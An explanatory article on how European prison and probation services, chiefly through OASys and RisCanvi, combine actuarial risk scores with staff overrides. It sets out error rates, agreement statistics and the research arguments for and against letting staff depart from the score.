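# Professional Override and Staff Reliance on Risk Scores in European Probation and Prisons

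## How scores and staff judgements are combined

Prison and probation services in Europe use risk assessment tools to estimate how likely a person is to offend again, or to cause serious harm, within a set period. Staff answer a list of questions about the person, and a formula turns the answers into a score. The result can affect how closely a probation officer supervises someone, which treatment programme a prisoner joins, and whether a prisoner gets temporary leave or parole. Staff may usually depart from the result. Their judgement affects the outcome in several ways, and the most visible is the professional override, a recorded decision by staff to replace the tool's risk level with another. Most of the European evidence concerns two tools, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prisons and probation use in England and Wales, and RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since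 2009.

### From answers to levels

An actuarial score is a risk estimate that a fixed formula calculates from recorded facts about a person. Suppose a tool adds 2 points for being under 25, 3 for having three or more earlier convictions and 2 for a current drug problem, and subtracts 1 for a steady job. A 23-year-old man with four earlier convictions, a steady job and no drug problem scores 2 + 3 − 1 = 4. The tool's designers also choose cut-off points that divide the scores into risk levels. If 2 or below is low, 3 to 5 is medium and 6 or more is high, the tool rates him as medium risk, along with anyone else who has the same answers.

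Real tools work in much the same way, though their weights come from different sources. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of RisCanvi for the Catalan justice department, describes two methods used in the tool. For violence within the prison, experts chose the weights. On the short version of the scale, a history of violence adds 3 points, a lack of money adds 2, and having been sentenced, rather than awaiting trial, subtracts 3. A sentenced prisoner with both problems scores 2, well under the 5 points needed for a high risk level. For general reoffending, RisCanvi uses logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit past cases. It then converts the weighted sum *s* into a value between 0 and 1 using the function 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>).

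The words "low" and "high" have no fixed meaning across tools, or even within one service. *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2020), which His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) last revised in March 2026, gives the bands for a predictor of serious reoffending within two years. Under 1% is low, 1 to 2.99% medium, 3 to 6.89% high, and 6.9% or more very high. For less serious violent reoffending, high starts at 60%. The bands for serious offences are much lower because such offences are rare. The average score for serious reoffending in the community caseload was about 1.6% in June 2023. Someone at 7% therefore poses a much higher risk of serious reoffending than the average person under supervision, but about 93 in 100 people with that score will not receive a sanction for a serious new offence within two years.

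Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, treats the choice of cut-off as a matter of penal policy, which cannot be settled by statistics. Setting a low cut-off puts security first, but it means that more people who would not have offended again face restrictions.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, the risk level takes effect without anyone's approval. European data protection law restricts this for decisions as weighty as release. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) cite Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. They say RisCanvi complies because it only supports a human decision. But the law professor Alejandro Huergo argues in AlgorithmWatch's *In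 Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that Article 22 "has a big hole for these cases", since the output binds nobody. Scores still settle smaller matters without a human decision. For example, prisoners who score high on RisCanvi's ten-question screening version go on to the full 43-question version.

A second possibility is that the score decides unless staff override it. *Betting Against the Odds* (Fréchette and Lussier, 2021) traces this design to a 1990 proposal by Andrews and colleagues, who wanted a middle way between strict formulas and unstructured clinical opinion. They added a "clinical override" to an existing actuarial instrument, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised. A later tool from the same family, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, also allows overrides, within limits. According to *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides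 in Risk/Needs Assessments*, a page by the tool's publisher, MHS, overrides are expected in fewer than 10% of cases under the manual, and staff are asked to record a rationale each time.

Staff can also decide after seeing the score. This arrangement borrows from structured professional judgement, in which staff consider a set list of factors but decide the final risk level themselves. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* explains that tools of this type produce no automatic score. A service can combine this approach with actuarial assessment by giving the assessor an actuarial score as one item of evidence.

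The last two designs differ in whether the tool sets a default level. Under the override design, the tool's level stands unless an officer changes it. Where staff set the level themselves, there is no default and no override to record, so researchers can only compare the score with the staff rating afterwards. A mismatch does not necessarily mean that staff disagreed with the score, because the two can measure different things. The English and Welsh predictor estimates the chance of a serious offence over two years, whereas the staff rating also covers how soon harm might occur, to whom, and in what circumstances.

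OASys combines staff judgement with actuarial scores. Justice Data Lab (2016), a Ministry of Justice service that evaluates rehabilitation schemes, calls it a "structured clinical risk assessment tool", but answers to the OASys questionnaire are also used in several actuarial predictors. Staff start from the predictors' scores, then use their own judgement to rate the risk of serious harm as low, medium, high or very high.

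RisCanvi uses the override design to set the risk level recorded in a prisoner's file. The program calculates a level of low, medium or high, and staff known as validators confirm or change it. Other people later decide on leave and parole, using the level as one piece of information.

### How staff depart from a tool

A recorded override is the easiest departure from a score to study, because the file contains the tool's level, the new level and often a reason. Cohen, Lowenkamp, Bechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, describe the typical case, in which an officer thinks a low score understates the danger and moves the person to a higher level of supervision. The Government of Canada's *Exploring inconsistencies between actuarial measures and final decisions* uses the word more broadly, for final case management decisions that do not match the actuarial result. Override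 rates from different countries may therefore measure different things.

Staff can also reach the risk level they want without an override, by changing the answers they enter into the tool until its result matches their own view. This is called item-level adjustment. The hypothetical 23-year-old above scored 4. If his officer thinks he is more dangerous than this score suggests, and answers "yes" to the question about a current drug problem despite having little evidence, his score rises to 6 and his risk level becomes high. The file then shows that the officer and the tool agree.

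How far staff can influence a score through their answers depends on the questions. Questions about age and past convictions leave almost no room for judgement, while those about attitudes, temper control and the seriousness of a drinking problem leave a good deal. HMPPS tells staff that the serious reoffending score can change with the way they answer such questions. Of RisCanvi's 43 items, 23 describe things that can change over time. When Justice Data Lab matched OASys records to reoffending data, it found people who had more than one assessment from the same day, with different answers to some of the questions. This may be ordinary inconsistency, but an honest judgement on a vague question and an adjustment made to reach a preferred risk level look the same in the data.

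Staff can also let the level stand and then ignore it when deciding on release or supervision. MHS describes a study by the criminologist Jill Viglione, based on 1,085 hours of observation and interviews, in which probation officers filled in the assessment and identified people's needs and responsivity issues, but did not use those findings in their decisions about treatment and supervision. Conversely, others may still rely on a score that staff have overridden. Singh and Castillo cite press reports from Catalonia of evaluation teams that lowered a high RisCanvi level and gave reasons, but prosecutors cited the original score as grounds for opposing parole. A count of overrides would include those cases as successful departures, even though prosecutors still used the score against the prisoner.

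### Errors and agreement in 100 cases

The invented table below follows 100 people for two years after assessment. To keep it small there are only two levels.

| Level from the tool | Final level set by staff | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| High | Low | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | High | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Low | Low | 9 | 59 | 68 |
| All | | 20 | 80 | 100 |

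The tool marked 16 (15 + 1) of the 80 people who did not reoffend as high risk. These are false positives, and the false positive rate is 20%. It marked 10 of the 20 people who reoffended as low risk. These are false negatives, and the false negative rate is 50%.

The error rate depends on which group is the denominator. Of the 26 people the tool marked high, 16 did not reoffend, so 62% of its high ratings were wrong even though its false positive rate is 20%. Press coverage sometimes confuses the two figures. AlgorithmWatch reported an 82% "false-positive rate" for RisCanvi, but that number is the share of predicted reoffenders who did not reoffend. In the same data, 57 of every 100 non-reoffenders were rated low risk, so the false positive rate was 43%.

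The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a tool ranks people, regardless of where the cut-off is set. It is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The tool rates the reoffender higher in 640 pairs and lower in 160, and the other 800 are ties. The AUC is therefore (640 + 800 / 2) / 1,600 = 0.65. Real scores have many more than two levels, so they produce fewer ties.

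An AUC of 0.65 is close to those measured for real tools. For general reoffending, Dribia Data Research measured an AUC of 0.68 for RisCanvi's screening version and 0.65 for the full version. Their error rates differed much more. The screening version had a false positive rate of 31% and a false negative rate of 40%. For the full version, the rates were 6% and 81% when only "high" counted as a prediction of reoffending. Much of this difference comes from where the cut-offs lie. The auditors concluded that no set of cut-offs could do well on every measure, and advised against choosing them on technical grounds alone.

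The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final level set by staff equals the level the tool produced. In the table it is 24 + 68 = 92%. This rate alone does not measure accuracy. Here the eight changes staff made increased false positives from 16 to 20 and left false negatives at 10, so the final levels are slightly worse than the tool's. If four of the six people whom staff moved to a higher level had reoffended, instead of one, the agreement rate would still be 92%, but the final levels would have missed 7 reoffenders, compared with the tool's 10, and produced one more false positive than the tool.

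### Deference or independent agreement

Jordi Camps, a senior official in the Catalan prison administration, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' level matches the algorithm's in 95% of cases or more. Such a high rate could result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough independent checking, but it could equally come from staff who think hard about every case.

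Some agreement between staff and a risk tool occurs by chance. If a tool rates 10% of people high risk and staff pick 10% at random, the two will match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. If both rate 5% high, they will match in just over 90%. Dribia Data Research found that most RisCanvi assessments come out low for every outcome the tool covers, so a large part of the agreement there would occur even if staff ignored the tool.

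Shared information further increases how often staff would agree with the algorithm without seeing its score. Singh and Castillo used Catalan prison records to build 78 alternative scoring models, which gave quite different weights to RisCanvi's items. Two models drawn at random gave the same prediction for 91% of the people released in 2019, though no model had access to another's answer. People who work from the same items may well reach similar judgements too. Castillo told El País (2021) that a human using RisCanvi's 43 items performs about as well as the algorithm. Equal accuracy does not prove that both identify the same individuals, but it makes a good deal of such agreement likely.

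Scores and staff judgements can also agree because officers adjusted individual items to make the score match their own view, which is the opposite of deference. Most case files lack the evidence a researcher needs to tell these explanations apart, which is either a judgement that staff recorded before the score appeared or cases in which the score was wrong and staff could have noticed.

Those who defend staff discretion and those who want staff to follow the score draw on the same limited records and disagree on three questions. The first is how often staff depart from the tool, and whether they mostly raise or lower risk levels. The second is why they do it. Staff may know something the formula leaves out, want a different kind of supervision for the person, or be acting defensively, which means choosing the decision that is easiest to justify if something goes wrong, even when it is not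 the best estimate. The third is whether the levels staff settle on predict reoffending better or worse than the score alone.

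## The case for letting staff depart from the score

Few advocates of discretion defend unaided judgement. Hart and Logan (2011), in *Formulation of Violence Risk Using Evidence-Based Assessments*, set it aside because no body of research supports it, and argue for structured professional judgement instead. They claim that the evidence about violence is always incomplete, so someone must use judgement to fill the gaps, and that research should guide this judgement without dictating the result.

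Official policy in Scotland is close to this. The Risk Management Authority, the public body that sets Scottish standards for risk assessment, recommends using tools to inform professional judgement and not to replace it. Its guide to choosing tools, *RATED Introduction* (2019), advises assessors to combine actuarial tools with structured judgement, and warns that every type of tool is weak when used alone to judge one person's risk. MHS reports that staff feel actuarial tools diminish their expert voice. It quotes interviews in which practitioners said that a checkbox for mental health kept them from describing how serious someone's problems were.

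### Facts the formula leaves out

A formula uses only the items its designers chose. In *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, McCafferty (2017) writes that supporters of overrides think staff can make a tool more accurate by adding information it lacks, such as a young person's history of abuse by parents.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example for departing from a score in 1954, and Grove and Meehl (1996) retell it in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. A sociologist has an equation that gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night, but then learns that X broke a leg a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with 0.84. The equation has no term for broken legs because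 they are too rare.

Suppose a 58-year-old prisoner with a long record of robbery scores high for violent reoffending, then has a stroke that leaves him unable to walk or use his right arm. If the tool has no item on physical health, the stroke does not change his score. An officer who lowers his risk level is doing what the sociologist should do. Staff can raise a level for the same reason, for example when a man with one old conviction scores low but they find letters in which he tells his brother how he will attack his former wife after release.

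Grove and Meehl accept that such facts can matter, even though their paper defends formulas. Each fact may be rare, but there can be many of them. If 50 different facts each apply to one person in 500, and nobody has more than one of them, they affect 10% of the caseload.

Meehl still thought that people used his example to justify far too many departures. In the broken-leg case, the fact and its effect are both nearly certain, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast stays at home. Facts about offenders rarely meet both conditions. The stroke meets both for street robbery, though the man could still threaten someone by telephone. The letters certainly exist, but not everyone who writes such a letter acts on it. If an officer lowers a man's risk level because his new girlfriend is a steadying influence, the officer may be wrong about the girlfriend or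 about how much difference a steadying influence makes.

Grove and Meehl also argue that when staff and formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in overall accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If staff were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall. Grove and Meehl compared human judges with formulas in 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violation. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the judges were in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. In most of the studies, the judges had more information than the formula. Grove and Meehl conclude that departures made in the belief that a case is special tend to be wrong. They think people overlook this because they dwell on the cases where they could have corrected the formula and forget those where they would have made a correct prediction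 wrong.

This conclusion goes further than the arithmetic allows. In a tied study, the judges' departures were right about as often as they were wrong. But a judge can disagree with a formula just by weighing the usual facts differently or inconsistently, and Grove and Meehl admit that such disagreements could hide a set of good overrides. Suppose staff disagree with the score in 100 cases. In 20 of them they have spotted an unusual fact, and they are right in 14. In the other 80 they have only weighed the ordinary facts differently, and they are right in 32. Overall they are right in 46 of the 100 cases, which is worse than the score, even though 70% of the departures based on an unusual fact are correct.

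In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated these two kinds of disagreement. They wrote that if research did find such a pattern, staff should learn to follow the formula in general and depart from it only in clear-cut cases. That advice fits the override design, in which an officer who has noticed nothing unusual can leave the tool's risk level unchanged.

### One person and the group average

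A score reflects how often people with similar answers reoffended in the past. Many defenders of discretion doubt that such a figure is enough to decide what to do about one person.

Hart, Cooke and Michie used statistics to question whether risk tools can estimate an individual's risk. *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* (Mossman, 2015) explains their reasoning with a card game they used, in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the player can be 95% confident of winning between 74% and 76% of the time. When Hart and his colleagues put a sample size of one into the same formula, the range for a single deal widened to between 12% and 99%. They applied the same method to data from two well-known risk tools and concluded that the margins of error made risk estimates for individuals "virtually meaningless".

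Mossman replies that the chance of winning the next deal is still 75%, and a player who knows the deck should bet on that basis. The huge range describes what someone who knew nothing about the deck could infer about it from a single deal. He illustrates the point again with two sisters who draw pennies from nine jars and bet on whether each came from the Denver mint. He set the numbers of draws and Denver pennies to match the reoffending data for one of the tools Hart's group had criticised. After 111 draws from the fourth jar, one sister estimates that about 17% of its pennies are from Denver, so 17 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next coin is from Denver. She would be foolish to ignore that estimate just because she is betting on only one coin. A probation officer choosing between weekly and monthly appointments is in much the same position, and Mossman's reply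 refutes the statistical version of the argument. He grants that there are other good reasons to be careful with actuarial statements about individuals, including the risk that a tool's figures do not hold for a different population.

A harder problem is deciding which group a person belongs to, and Grove and Meehl accept that this problem is real. Consider a 52-year-old woman on probation for arson. Women, people over 50 and people convicted of arson all have different reoffending rates. Each rate can be correct for its group, and she belongs to all three. Researchers cannot combine every fact about her, because ten yes-or-no facts already divide people into 1,024 groups, most of which would contain too few past cases to give a stable rate. The designers of a tool choose one way to group everybody, and an officer may have good reason to think it suits this woman badly. But an officer who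 prefers another group is still relying on a group. Grove and Meehl note that when an insurance company's own doctor disagrees with a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the actuarial finding.

Hart and Logan raise a different objection, which Mossman's penny example does not address. They ask what a "10% likelihood of violence" means. It might mean a 10% chance that a man with persecutory delusions will kill his family with an axe in the next week or so, or a 10% chance that at some point in ten years he will do something to somebody that meets the definition of violence. The same number could therefore call for quite different responses.

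Their alternative is a procedure such as the Risk for Sexual Violence Protocol. The assessor gathers information on the case and rates 22 risk factors, once for the past year and once for the time before it. The assessor then decides which factors are likely to help cause this person's future offending or make it harder to manage, and writes short scenarios of what the person might do. Each plausible scenario leads to a plan for monitoring, treatment, supervision and the safety of possible victims. The assessor records an overall judgement last, without using a formula. For a prisoner who abused children he met as a football coach, one scenario might be that he volunteers at a club in a new town, and another that he contacts children online. The first calls for a ban on coaching and a warning to local agencies, and the second for checks on his phone and computer, but the prison could not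 tell from even an accurate score which of these measures to arrange.

That is a good reason to use judgement in planning supervision, but a weaker reason to change the risk level, because the assessor could leave the tool's level alone and put the scenarios in the plan. Hart and Logan claim that structured judgement is more useful to the people who have to prevent the violence. They rate the predictive validity of both approaches as "fair" or "moderate", with no difference between them. Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, likewise see little evidence that one validated instrument predicts violence better than another.

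### Change since the last conviction

Some items in a risk tool, such as age at first conviction, are static, so nothing a person does later can improve them. Hart and Logan point to Static-99, a ten-item tool for men charged with or convicted of sexually motivated offences. Its users may not adjust the estimate for anything outside the test, such as poor health or completed treatment, and must use additional actuarial tools instead.

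A woman with 12 convictions for theft, all committed to pay for heroin, might now have a job, clean drug tests and 18 months of treatment behind her. A tool based only on her convictions may still give her much the same score as when she was sentenced, and an officer who could not override it would have to keep her under supervision designed for someone still using heroin. Risk can also rise. A man who scored low at the start of his probation might, six months later, have lost his flat, started drinking again and begun waiting outside his former partner's workplace. His officer may learn all this in one appointment. The Risk Management Authority's *Framework for Risk Assessment, Management and Evaluation* (2011), a set of shared principles for Scottish agencies, calls for practice that is tailored to the individual and responsive to change.

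The strength of this argument depends on the tool. Many newer tools, including RisCanvi, have items on factors that can change, so an officer can rescore those items instead of overriding the score. An override is still useful if the tool has no item for what has changed or if a decision cannot wait for a new assessment. But if the officer records the man's drinking as a serious problem and then raises his risk level because he drinks, the drinking counts twice. MHS calls this "double dipping" and recommends treating the problem instead of raising the level.

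An officer who lowers the woman's level because she has done well in treatment is assuming that people who do well in treatment commit fewer thefts afterwards. Grove and Meehl observe that anyone who chooses an intervention relies on a prediction of this kind. To find out whether the prediction holds, the officer would still need statistics on what happened to earlier patients.

### A person who can be asked why

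The Scottish framework treats the practitioner as the assessor, and the tool as something the practitioner applies skilfully and within his or her competence. The Scottish Government says that the police, prisons, criminal justice social work and forensic mental health services all support the framework. The *Criminal Justice (Scotland) Act 2003* also requires anyone whose functions include assessing risk to have regard to the Authority's standards.

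One argument for letting staff depart from the score is that a probability cannot determine how far to restrict someone's freedom. The Risk Management Authority asks for restrictions in proportion to the need to protect others, and acknowledges that some people will unexpectedly cause harm and others will unexpectedly stop offending. Someone has to decide how much restriction a 20% risk justifies and defend that decision to the person restricted.

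Suppose a prison team is preparing a parole report on a man whom the tool rates as high risk. He objects that he committed all his assaults while he was in a gang, which he left four years ago. If the team must adopt the tool's rating, it can show him which answers produced the rating, but his objection cannot change it. If the team may depart from the rating, it has to accept or reject his objection and give a reason, and the parole authority can question the team about that reason.

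An officer can answer for following a score only if they were free to depart from it. Someone who cannot change the risk level can be held to account for little more than filling in the form correctly. Accountability is therefore a reason to give staff the power to override, but it does not settle how often they should use it. It could also encourage defensive practice, since the Authority wants decisions to be "defensible" and a high rating may be easier to defend than a low one.

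### What the records should contain if this view is right

If staff depart from scores because of rare and decisive facts, the cases they override should differ from the rest in a way that a second officer reading the file could recognise. A low override rate is not enough to show this, since staff who accept scores uncritically would also override rarely.

Staff should both raise and lower risk levels, although not necessarily equally often. Suppose 100 people are rated medium risk and 30 of them reoffend. Ten of the 100 have an 80% risk because of circumstances the tool does not cover, so they account for 8 of the 30. The other 90 account for 22, a rate of 24%. An officer who spots all ten will raise ten levels and lower none, because 24% may still count as medium risk. Across a whole service, though, there will also be changes that lower risk, such as strokes, recoveries and broken ties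 with old associates. If staff almost never lower a level, they are probably responding to something other than the facts the tool leaves out.

The recorded reasons should name those facts. A note that the person "has a history of violence" does not justify a departure if the tool has already counted the violence. The decision should also depend little on which officer has the case. Schaefer and Williamson (2018), in *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools*, surveyed probation and parole staff and found that those with longer service, and those who were more emotionally exhausted, had greater odds of not using assessment tools as intended. Their measures covered how staff entered data as well as departures from the results, so the finding is not about overrides alone. Long service may bring real knowledge, but it is harder to see how exhaustion could improve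 an officer's judgment of an offender.

Finally, the changes should make predictions more accurate. Among people the tool rated medium, those whom staff raised to high should reoffend more often than those left at medium, and those whom staff lowered should reoffend less often. If 30% of each group reoffends, the officers' reasons added nothing to the prediction. In McCafferty's own study of young people in Ohio, the original levels predicted reoffending better than the adjusted ones, which counts against overrides. Such comparisons need care, because a higher level usually brings closer supervision, which may prevent some offences and bring others to light. Hart and Logan claim only equal accuracy, so a tie would be consistent with their position, but it would weaken the argument that overrides correct the score.

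## The case for keeping staff to the score

Those who want to restrict overrides start from an older question, whether a professional or a formula better predicts what a person will do. Researchers call a professional's judgment clinical prediction, even when the professional is a probation officer, and call the use of a formula statistical or actuarial prediction. Both methods can draw on test results and an interviewer's impressions, but a formula combines them by a fixed rule, while a professional decides how to weigh them in each case.

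### Formula against judgement

The earliest comparison of professional and statistical forecasts that Grove and Meehl know of concerned parole. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each person, such as age and type of offence, and counted how many favoured success. Prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the results for two of them. When they predicted success, they were right in 85% and 80% of cases, against 76% for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right in 30% and 51%, against 69% for the count. The psychiatrists also set aside some cases as doubtful, whereas the count covered everyone.

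Meehl's 1954 book gathered between 16 and 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly he chose them. Nearly all concerned success in education or training, reoffending, or recovery from serious mental illness. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better, and Grove and Meehl later counted the exception as a tie. Meehl was cautious about the result because he knew little about the clinicians' skill, and because some researchers had tested an equation on the same people they used to build it, which makes an equation look better than it is.

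*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers rated prisoners on their prospects under supervision and their risk of new crime, dangerous crime and assault. About a quarter of those released failed on parole within a year, and the interviewers' ratings did not predict which ones. The highest correlation between a rating and the outcome was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A model using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak. The follow-up could not show whether the parole board was right to refuse release to 15% of prisoners.

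Later reviews measured the difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covered the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl had already summarised. It found formulas about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. A 2006 meta-analysis of 67 studies by Ægisdóttir and colleagues found statistical methods 13% more accurate overall and 17% more accurate for violent or criminal behaviour, according to *Training to See Risk* by Oleson, VanBenschoten and colleagues. If these are relative gains and staff alone would judge 60 people in 100 correctly, a formula that was 17% more accurate would judge about 70 correctly. Even a formula that is only as accurate as staff can be preferable, because it may save considerable time and expense, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued in 1989.

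The evidence on offending is weaker than these figures suggest. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, traced nine reviews back to the 46 studies of unstructured judgement they relied on. Two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many treated decisions such as release as forecasts, although a board may refuse release because the original crime was serious. None of the nine reviews directly compared risk tools with unstructured judgement. A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, pooled 31 studies that did, covering 45,673 judgements, and found that the tools' total scores predicted offending significantly better. The tools' advantage therefore looks real, though its size in a modern probation service is uncertain.

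### Why people combine facts badly

Clinicians are often good at noticing relevant facts but can be poor at combining them. In one study that Dawes and colleagues describe, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relationship to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine ratings predicted survival to some extent.

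One reason to keep staff to the score is that their judgments are inconsistent. An officer whose client robbed a shop after losing his job may treat unemployment as alarming that week and give it little weight a month later. Suppose that the officer's average opinion of each case, taken over many days, would correlate 0.30 with reoffending, but that half the variation in single ratings is day-to-day fluctuation. A single rating would then correlate only about 0.21 with reoffending (0.30 × √0.5), while a formula that copied the officer's average opinion would keep the full 0.30. Dawes and colleagues note that formulas with different weights often give similar predictions, as long as each fact counts in the right direction.

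Officers also rate the same person differently. Oleson and colleagues showed more than 1,000 US federal probation officers a filmed interview with a man in his fifties who had a long history of methamphetamine addiction and firearms charges, but now had a job, a stable home and no current drug use. Without a tool, about half rated him moderate risk, 30% low/moderate, 17% high and 2% low. After training on the federal risk tool, the officers used it to score the same case, and 91% rated him low/moderate, the level the researchers treated as correct. The experiment measured agreement with the tool, not whether the man reoffended. In the unaided round, the officers also had to decide for themselves what each level meant. Even so, a client's supervision should not depend so heavily on which officer handles the case.

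People also count related facts twice. Extra information is useful only if it adds something new. Suppose 100 people have long criminal records and 40% of them reoffend, while another 100 have short records and 10% reoffend. Eighty of those with long records and 20 of those with short records have friends who offend. Suppose also that such friends make no difference to reoffending among people with the same kind of record. Then 34 of the 100 people with such friends will reoffend (32 with long records and 2 with short), compared with 16 of the 100 without (8 from each group). An officer who has noticed that people with such friends reoffend about twice as often is right, but an officer who raises the risk level of a man with a long record because of his friends is counting his record again.

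Pollock quotes a similar lesson from Meehl about combining facts. In sexual offending, the most common example concerns victims. In *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*, Helmus (2021) describes often seeing reports that claim a scale understates a man's risk because he has more victims than convictions. People convicted of sexual offences typically report between two and ten times as many victims as their records show, so this barely distinguishes him from the others. One recent study found that the number of victims predicts sexual reoffending, but nobody has tested whether adding it to existing scales improves their predictions.

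A striking fact can mislead even when it is new. Dawes once told colleagues on a graduate admissions committee that they would see only applicants who had passed a statistical screening, but he secretly included some who had failed it but had a particular strength. No one noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a chance of admission, because others with better scores had comparable strengths. Similarly, an officer impressed by a high-risk man's new job may forget that some past offenders with his score also had new jobs, and that the reoffending rate for that score already includes them.

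Experience could correct these habits if officers learned how their forecasts turned out. Helmus cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that experts can outperform formulas when their field is highly regular and they get plenty of practice with prompt feedback. Risk assessment offers little regularity or prompt feedback. An officer may never hear what happened to a client after supervision ended, and reoffending can depend on something as unpredictable as which old friend a parolee meets in the first few days after release.

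Two experiments that Viljoen and colleagues describe suggest that feedback makes a large difference to how well people predict reoffending. In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial American risk tool. After each of their 50 predictions, the participants learned whether they had been right. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback in a 2020 study, risk tools were clearly more accurate than the participants.

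### A ban on overrides

Some researchers conclude that staff should not be able to change the result of a risk assessment. Helmus writes that overrides of risk scales "should not be used under any circumstances". Her review covers men charged with or convicted of sexual offences, but much of her evidence comes from wider groups. She cites a meta-analysis that found three studies in which overrides made predictions worse, and a large Ontario study that found the same. *Risk Assessment Overrides* reports that overrides also made predictions worse in US federal supervision.

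A milder policy would let staff override scores only rarely. Helmus describes one service that trained staff in this research and asked them to override scores in no more than about 5% of cases. The original scores still predicted better than the adjusted ones. Adding more decision-makers may not help either. In Minnesota, a committee that included a prison warden, a police officer and a treatment specialist set risk levels for 441 people leaving prison, using risk scales and whatever else it thought relevant. The scale's level was strongly related to later arrests for sexual offences, while the committee's level had little or no relationship to them.

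Helmus suggests several explanations. Evaluators may give new facts too much weight, or may mistake their disgust at a sexual offence for a judgement of risk. They also disagree about when an override is justified. One study measured their agreement at 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. If two evaluators reading the same file would rarely override the same people, most overrides probably reflect the evaluator more than the offender. Looser rules also leave more room for bias. Helmus cites research on experts hired by opposing sides in court, whose scores tended to favour the side that hired them. The effect was much smaller on Static-99R, a sexual offending scale with detailed scoring rules, than on a checklist with more subjective criteria.

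She concedes that scales leave out relevant facts and that an evaluator must decide whether a scale suits the person at all. At the time of her review, no actuarial tool had been validated for women who had committed sexual offences, so she considered professional judgement the best option for them. She also accepts that facts outside the scale should carry more weight in truly exceptional cases, such as a man who announces his plan to reoffend or one with a severe mobility impairment. There is also preliminary evidence, from a small number of cases, that overrides that lower the risk level have merit.

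Helmus reconciles these concessions with a ban "under any circumstances" by having the evaluator report the score unchanged, then explain separately why this person may differ from others with the same score. Anyone deciding on release can then see both the score and the evaluator's opinion. If they follow the opinion, the effect may be the same as an override, but the original estimate stays in the report and the evaluator has to argue against it openly.

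In Catalonia, such a rule would stop validators from changing a RisCanvi level, although they could still attach their reasons for disagreeing. The rule would be harder to apply in England and Wales, where there is no default level to protect. The nearest equivalent there would be to show the actuarial score beside the staff rating whenever someone relies on that rating.

### When the officer has seen the score

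Most of the older studies compared a formula's predictions with those of someone who had not seen its result. An officer who overrides has seen the score, and may depart from it in only a few cases. *Risk Assessment Overrides* accepts that overriding is not the same as purely clinical judgement. Grove and Meehl admit that poor overall results for judgement can hide a few good overrides.

A few experiments tested people who knew the formula's prediction. Pollock quotes Meehl's account of a study in which 14 counsellors forecast the grades of 543 new students. When counsellors knew the statistical prediction, their own forecasts still tended to be less accurate than the formula's, although the difference was of borderline significance. Access to the statistical table did help the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones.

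Dawes and colleagues report similar results elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers told people that a simple rule picked the winner of a baseball award 70% of the time. Participants would have got 14 answers right by always following the rule, but they averaged fewer. Those who knew more about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they followed the rule less often. None of this involved offenders, and Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried the arrangement in only a few settings.

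Some results also favour combining the two. A study of business forecasting recommended giving half the weight to a model and half to a manager, who knew things that were not in the model. In intensive care, a doctor who had examined the patients predicted outcomes better than one scoring system, though a later version of the system beat such judgements. Dawes and colleagues would rather put the professional's extra knowledge, including overall impressions, into the formula and use the data to set its weight, whereas an officer who overrides a score chooses the weight case by case.

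The older literature therefore supports giving staff a score and making it the default, but it cannot justify a ban on overrides by itself. Officers cannot learn from the score alone whether it already reflects a new fact, and it gives them no feedback. Having the score does help with inconsistency, because an officer who leaves the risk level unchanged adds no variation. Justifying a ban requires studies of actual overrides, and existing records make it hard to separate an officer's foresight from the effects of the supervision that followed.

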